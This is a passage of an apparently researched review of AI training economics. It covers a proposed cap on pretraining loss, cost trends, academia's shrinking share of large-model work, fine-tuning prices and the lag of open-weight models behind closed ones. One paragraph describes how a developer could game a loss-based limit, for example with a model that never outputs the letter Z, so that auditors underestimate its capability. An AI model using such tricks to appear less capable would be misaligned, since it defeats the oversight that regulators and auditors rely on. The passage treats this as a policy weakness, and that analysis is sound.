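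Ivanov measured how fast ability grows when loss stays the same, using 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted each model's score on Epoch's index as a linear function of its release date and its base model's loss, corrected for vocabulary. Together, these two variables explained 90% of the variation in scores.

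At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52% of the progress (interval 35% to 75%) would have continued even if loss had not changed. The result was about the same whichever kind of text Ivanov used to measure loss.

This estimate is rough. Nineteen models are not many for separating the effect of loss from the effect of time, especially if newer models also tend to have lower losses. The release date also reflects everything besides loss that improved, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Using only one developer's models could change the estimate considerably, although 52% stayed within the error bars. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 was 22 points, more than three years'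 progress at Ivanov's rate. But that jump included the introduction of reasoning, which all 19 of Ivanov's models already had.

These findings matter for Pachocki's proposal that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models better. If Ivanov's estimate applied to the leading companies, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller because developers would move effort from pretraining to work the limit didn't cover, a problem Kaplan also raises. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also look for better training methods while the limit was in place, then make rapid progress once it was lifted.

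A developer could also raise a model's loss so that the model seems less capable than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would easily notice this, but a change of vocabulary or training objective would be harder to judge because a developer might have good reasons for it. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on pre-training perplexity, preferably one that also restricts research into better training methods.

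Pachocki acknowledges some difficulties, including that nobody knows how low the loss can go. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.89 for the largest Llama 3 model, 0.075 above the fitted floor. Sardana and colleagues found that fitted floors are unreliable, so this small gap doesn't establish that pretraining has almost nothing left to gain on that kind of text. Even a small fall in average loss can matter if it comes from the few tokens that require difficult reasoning. OpenAI's loss on code fell by less than 0.1 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, yet people who used both models could easily tell them apart.

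## Who can still train, fine-tune and study large models

Since 2020, some kinds of work with large models have become much easier and others much harder. The largest pretraining runs now cost more than a university can spend, but anyone with a few hundred dollars can fine-tune a model with over a trillion parameters. Research groups can download and examine the parameters of models that are a few months behind the best closed ones. They can use most closed models through a company's interface, but OpenAI is withdrawing the option to fine-tune its models.

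### The cost of the largest training runs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. Compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by about 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives 3.4, so cheaper computing has offset only a small part of the growth.

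Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) made an earlier, lower estimate in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They added up the costs of hardware, energy and staff and found that the total had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. In a summary of this work, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), they expected the largest models to cost over a billion dollars to train by 2027.

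The highest known training cost has risen more slowly than either rate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch's database over time. By July 2026 the record was hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, or a doubling each year. At 3.5 times a year, it would have grown more than sixtyfold. The chart may omit the most expensive recent runs, because Epoch's data give no training compute for models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The largest run with an estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, or 24 times GPT-4's compute.

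Lourie and colleagues note that experiments, rather than the final training run, account for most of the cost of developing a model. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that pays for running models for customers, but a competitor would need to match much of the rest.

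### The academic share

Kaplan and colleagues' advice to build larger models implied that the developers with the most money would have the best models. The same year, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) warned about the effect on research in *The De-democratization of AI*, a study of 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. Large technology companies and universities in the world's top 50 had increased their participation in the main AI conferences since deep learning took off in 2012. The gap between large companies and less prestigious universities had widened, and text analysis linked this to access to computing power. Ahmed and Wahed called it the "compute divide". The race to build models like GPT-3 cannot have started this divide, because it was already visible in 2020.

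*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) covers 650 notable models, meaning ones that were highly cited, historically important or the best of their time. Among the quarter that used the most compute for their period, the share made by academic laboratories fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams entirely from industry made 81% of this group. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released that year, industry alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one.

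More recently, Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* found that industry produces more than 90% of notable frontier models, according to the consultancy BCG. The two studies define their categories differently, so the figures don't show how much industry's share has grown since 2022.

The gap is much smaller in everyday research. Besiroglu and colleagues also collected the hardware described in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference. Teams with industry authors used hardware about five times as powerful as other teams, and only about 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. Across 25 subfields, a 10% rise in compute-related words in abstracts went with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. That is only a correlation, and companies may favour commercially promising fields that also need a lot of compute.

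An earlier survey of more than 400 AI researchers by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that they saw talent as a tighter constraint than compute. Academics and people in industry differed little in how much compute they used or how much they worried about it. These results are compatible with the other findings because most AI research does not involve pretraining large language models. Researchers also tend to choose questions they have the resources to study, so a survey about their projects may miss those they never considered.

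The difference in equipment is probably growing. The *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) compares shared computing clusters at about 50 leading American universities with government and industrial ones. University capacity grows by about 18% a year, compared with 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. At these rates, universities would have 2.3 times their current capacity after five years, and industry would have 18 times its current capacity.

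### What academic hardware can pretrain

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about their computing resources in April 2024. A typical researcher could use four GPUs for several days, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. About two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing cluster at three out of five or lower. Between 70% and 80% used GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, running models or training small ones, while 17% pretrained models with under a billion parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels, so the sample may not be representative.

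They then measured how quickly such hardware could pretrain existing models. Pythia-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. Four A100s would take 41 days with standard settings, or 18 with faster software and a well-chosen combination of memory-saving methods. The table gives the fastest times in days for the Pythia models, estimated from timed training steps.

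| Parameters | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 77 | 32 |

A well-equipped group can therefore pretrain a 1-billion-parameter model, or a 2.8-billion-parameter model if it can wait longer. But these training times are for one successful run, and a controlled experiment needs several. A machine with four A100s cost about $85,000, although two of the newer H100s would do the same job for $60,000.

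Public computing schemes could help researchers work with larger models. Besiroglu and colleagues mention the US National AI Research Resource and the UK's AI Research Resource, and recommend prioritising work that industry is likely to neglect, such as interpretability and safety. Switzerland's scheme is among the larger ones, with 10,000 H100s for the country's universities, according to Khandelwal and colleagues. By comparison, the largest AI data centre that Epoch knows of, xAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s.

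If each H100 sustains 0.4×10^15 operations a second, 10,000 of them could match the training compute of Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model of early 2026, in about 17 days. They would need four years to match Grok 4's. A national scheme that gave one project the whole machine could therefore pretrain a model close to the best open-weight ones, if the project had the engineers and the data, but it could not match the largest companies.

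### Fine-tuning with a trillion parameters

The largest open-weight models now have many more parameters than GPT-3, but nearly all of them are mixture-of-experts models, so the memory needed for fine-tuning has grown much faster than the arithmetic. Tunguz reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its successor, K3.1-Pro, has 104 billion active parameters, so fine-tuning it takes about 40% less arithmetic per token than fine-tuning GPT-3, but it needs 16 times the memory.

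The next table compares four models. Full fine-tuning takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, while the frozen parameters take 2 bytes each with LoRA and half a byte with QLoRA. The last column gives the price of training on 10 million tokens with Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, calculated from Tinker's late-2026 price list, *Models & Pricing*.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Full fine-tuning | Frozen, 16-bit | Frozen, 4-bit | Tinker price |
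|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion (all) | 128 GB | 16 GB | 4 GB | $4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion (5 billion) | 1.9 TB | 234 GB | 59 GB | $7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 16 TB | 2 TB | 0.5 TB | $48 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 45 TB | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | $320 |

Fully fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model would take 200 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, which few universities could provide. QLoRA stores the frozen parameters at 4 bits, so they would fit on one server with eight such GPUs, leaving about 140 GB for everything else. The QLoRA experiments stopped at 65 billion parameters, so it is less certain that the method would work as well for a model this large.

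A service like Tinker removes the memory problem for its users. Thinking Machines holds the model on its own chips, trains LoRA matrices for the customer and charges by the token. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker opened to everyone in December 2025 and had added Kimi K2, its first model with a trillion parameters. Tinker sets prices for mixture-of-experts models by their active parameters, so training Kimi-K2.6 costs $4.84 per million tokens, little more than the $4.10 for Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary model with 27 billion parameters. The price for Kimi-K2.6 rises to $15.40 with a context of 128,000 tokens.

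For small models, renting GPUs can be cheaper than using Tinker. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as the raw GPU time for a model that users could run themselves. By that estimate, the GPU time for training Qwen3-8B costs 10 to 22 cents per million tokens. Huynh was writing for a cloud vendor, which has an interest in the comparison. But on 10 million tokens, renting saves only two or three dollars, less than the time a researcher would spend setting up the software is worth.

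Reinforcement learning costs much more because the model must generate its own training data. Suppose a group trains on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, and the average attempt is 2,000 tokens long. That makes 640 million tokens, and Tinker charges both for generating them and for training on them. The total is about $670 for Qwen3-8B, $6,600 for Kimi-K2.6 and $36,000 for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. A student can now afford supervised fine-tuning of the largest open models, but would need a grant to run a series of reinforcement-learning experiments on them.

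### Closed models

Companies that keep their models' parameters private can still let customers fine-tune them through an interface, and OpenAI did so for years. It is now ending the service in stages, according to OpenAI's developer documentation:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start.
- From 2 July, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could not create new training jobs.
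- From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will not be able to create them either.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last training jobs. The timetable covers only self-serve fine-tuning, so large customers may still be able to make private arrangements.

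In the OpenAI developer forum discussion *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one user wrote that the company already offered only the GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning. All of these models came out in April 2025, and reinforcement learning on o4-mini cost $100 an hour.

The retirement schedule also limits research that needs no fine-tuning. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI will shut it down on 11 December 2026. After that, outsiders will not be able to repeat experiments on it through the standard interface. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring its main models, but may give only two weeks' notice for a preview model. Thinking Machines also removed all six Llama models from Tinker in June 2026, though anyone who had downloaded their parameters could keep using them elsewhere.

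Some models are not available to the public. Epoch's data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased. OpenAI recommends "the most capable cyber model available to you" to customers losing an older computer-security model, which suggests that access varies by customer.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

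Other tests show longer delays. In October 2026, Epoch put the gap in computer-security skills at six to seven months. Semafor (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months. On a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind.

Measuring the gap in months can make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, because it counts the time since a closed model first reached the same score and ignores later closed releases. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another index, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60.

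Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 on Epoch's index in April 2026, while OpenAI's largest open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, had scored 141 the previous August. Of the 26 models on Tinker's price list, 16 come from Chinese companies and the rest from NVIDIA, OpenAI and Thinking Machines, which runs Tinker. Only two of the 26 are base models, both from Alibaba's Qwen family. Researchers who study fine-tuning often need a base model, so they depend heavily on a few companies continuing to release them. Developers cannot take back parameters already downloaded, but if they stopped releasing new models, open models would fall further behind closed ones every month.

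Testing a finished model on a benchmark requires only an interface. Many of the experiments on fine-tuning needed the parameters as well:

- Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues stored models at lower precision to measure the damage.
- Hu and colleagues compared LoRA's correction with the original matrix.
- Springer and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining, which few developers publish.
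- Ivanov measured the probabilities that models gave to each token of a text.

An interface that returns only text allows none of this. A service like Tinker allows more, but a group that wants to examine a model's internal signals still needs to load the model on a machine it controls.

Besiroglu and colleagues found that academics had already turned to models made by industry. Google released BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers that used or studied it more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Using industry models has kept academics involved in research on large models, but it also gives companies some influence over what academics study.

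### Whether cheap models will catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues from scaling laws that a few companies will not keep the best models to themselves, although rising costs seem to imply that they will. Each further fall in loss takes more compute than the last, so even a company whose budget grows exponentially should eventually gain very little from the extra spending.

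They compare a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on a training run with a leading developer who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from better chips, which give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. A version of the Chinchilla law converts compute into loss:

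L = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The table gives the results when $1,000 initially buys 10^20 FLOP. The loss columns show only the loss above the floor of 1.7. The last column divides the first loss by the second.

| Years | Leader's spending compared with the meek developer's | Meek loss | Leader's loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 46 times | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
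| 5 | 580 times | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 15 | 200 million times | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 19 |

The difference peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader's spending keeps growing. Murray's *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems* puts the peak at roughly five years, which doesn't match the published formula and constants. The assumed rates are still reasonably close to Epoch's latest figures, which are 3.5 for spending and 1.49 for chips.

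Gundlach and colleagues expect people who only want to run a model to catch up much sooner. They assume that the size of model a fixed budget can run effectively grows ninefold a year. As evidence, they show that the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come close to the top score on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. But when they compared models by parameter count, as a rough stand-in for training budget, the gap seemed constant or growing. They call the data inconclusive.

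The predicted difference in loss is still large enough to matter. Gundlach and colleagues count $1,000 as a leading budget in 2017, so 2026 is the ninth year, when the formula gives a difference of about 0.10 nats. That is slightly more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's code, although the comparison is rough because the text is different. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal judge would need in order to tell with 95% reliability which of two models predicts better. The judge would need 13 tokens at a difference of 0.20 nats, and still only about 30 at 0.09.

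*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, narrows the claim considerably. It calls a measure of performance "meek" if the difference between a developer with fast-growing compute and one with slow-growing compute eventually shrinks to zero. Any measure with an upper limit, such as a score out of 100, is meek because both developers' models end up close to that limit. Under some mild conditions, a measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and many useful measures grow faster.

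The length of task that a model can complete has no upper limit. Suppose a task consists of n steps, and the model fails at each step with a small probability ε. For a fixed chance q of completing the whole task, the longest task it can handle is approximately:

n ≈ −log(q) / ε

Halving a model's error rate doubles the length of the tasks it can complete. If the error rate is proportional to the reducible loss, the last column of the table gives the leader's advantage in task length, which grows from 1.8 times after three years to 19 times after fifteen. Over the same period, the difference in loss between the two models falls from 0.20 to 0.03.

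The right measure therefore depends on what people need the models for. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a larger computer helps only against other chess programs. For research groups, a cheap model may soon be good enough to sort documents or label data, while a model that can carry out a month-long project may remain expensive. Some dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon, also have a threshold. A model that passes it is dangerous even if better ones exist, so cheap models could eventually become a risk too.

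The argument also assumes that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms. If the leading developer kept all of them secret, the difference in loss would peak at 0.55 nats instead of 0.20, and would still be 0.49 after ten years. The actual difference is presumably somewhere in between. Magic's estimate that its training recipe is 15 times as efficient as that of one open-weight model suggests that some methods do not spread quickly. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that the meek developer still catches up on limited measures as long as some shared progress continues.

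Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning, in which language models can learn things that no human text contains. This is a serious gap because much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. Some of the efficiency gains they count on come from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. A developer who relies on distillation needs someone else to keep paying for the larger model.

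Epoch's estimates give some support to both sides. The compute figures are rough, especially for Grok 4 and GPT-5.

| Model | Release | Parameters public | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | no | 2.1×10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | no | 5×10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | 6.6×10^25 | 150 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | August 2025 | yes | 4.9×10^24 | 141 |
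| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | yes | 4.2×10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | yes | 5.8×10^24 | 148 |

A lead from compute alone evidently doesn't last long. Six months after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 matched it with about 1/86 of the estimated compute. Kimi K2.5 also came within 2 points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth of GPT-5's estimated compute. The margins of error overlap in both comparisons.

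But the developers of these open models have large budgets. At the prices Gundlach and colleagues assume, carried forward to 2026, the compute for Kimi K2.5 would cost about $11 million, roughly ten thousand times the $1,000 budget. The short delay between closed and open models shows that companies with millions of dollars can follow those with billions, but it is little evidence of whether groups with thousands can. In the MIT model, a developer with $1,000 reaches the leader's fifth-year loss only after almost ten years, and that delay keeps getting longer.

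The argument that rising scale concentrates research is right about pretraining, where the academic share has collapsed. It is much weaker for fine-tuning and studying models, because some of the companies that can afford pretraining give away the models they train. This access depends on those companies' business decisions, which scaling laws cannot predict.

### Small models and small experiments

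A group without a large budget can fine-tune a small model for a narrow task. In *Laboratory-Scale AI* (2024), Wolfe, Slaughter and colleagues compared three open models of about 7 billion parameters with GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's best model. They fine-tuned the open models with QLoRA on a single 16 GB GPU that cost $0.32 an hour to rent. The tasks included deciding whether two public records referred to the same person and checking climate claims against evidence.

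| Model | Matching records | Checking climate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best prompt | 97% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B, best prompt | 83% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 97% | 75% |
| Llama-2-7B, best prompt | 77% | 25% |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 97% | 74% |

Fine-tuning the small model Mistral on 4,298 climate claims and testing it once cost $3.49. After that, each pass over the 1,535 test claims cost $0.29, compared with $2.60 for GPT-4-Turbo without examples in its prompt. Mistral was cheaper overall from the second pass, though it took almost three times as long to run. At Tinker's late-2026 prices, training Qwen3-8B on a similar amount of text would cost about $0.32.

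Wolfe and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI allowed only in an experimental programme, and this gave the small models an advantage in the comparison. The 3-point lead on climate claims is also barely larger than chance would explain. The small models did worse at recognising toxic comments, where Mistral reached 57% after fine-tuning and GPT-4-Turbo 71%. Fine-tuning also made Mistral less likely to indicate that it lacked the information to answer a question. GPT-4-Turbo is long out of date, but the result probably still holds for narrow tasks with a few thousand good examples.

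Small groups can also use scaling laws to study pretraining, by training many tiny models and working out how the results change with size. Lourie and colleagues argue that this works better than most researchers believe. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one GPU. If the training text grows in proportion to the model, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

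Small models need many runs because they are very sensitive to their training settings. At 4 million parameters, about 8% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. A group can therefore search thoroughly with small models, whose runs take little compute, and make only small adjustments as the models grow.

Lourie and colleagues tested the approach on an old dispute about the design of the transformer. Its layers include a step called normalisation, which keeps the internal numbers in a stable range. The original design put this step after each part of a layer, while most later models put it before, a design researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on. Lourie and colleagues trained about 1,500 models with 4, 34 or 134 million parameters, using roughly as much compute as five runs at a billion parameters. The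 later design was easier to tune and improved faster with size over the range they tested, which agrees with the established view.

Their data could not show which design would be better at very large scale. The original design appeared to overtake the other eventually if each had its own irreducible loss, but not if they shared the same one. Irreducible loss is very hard to estimate from small models. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to separate sets of 128 runs, the estimates varied wildly. The method is also unsuited to comparing training texts, because models trained on different text can have the same loss but different abilities. Yet Patel and Han estimate that better text has contributed more to recent progress than better model designs, at least in small models. A small group can use these experiments to find a promising design, but someone with a large cluster still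 has to confirm that the advantage holds at larger scale.
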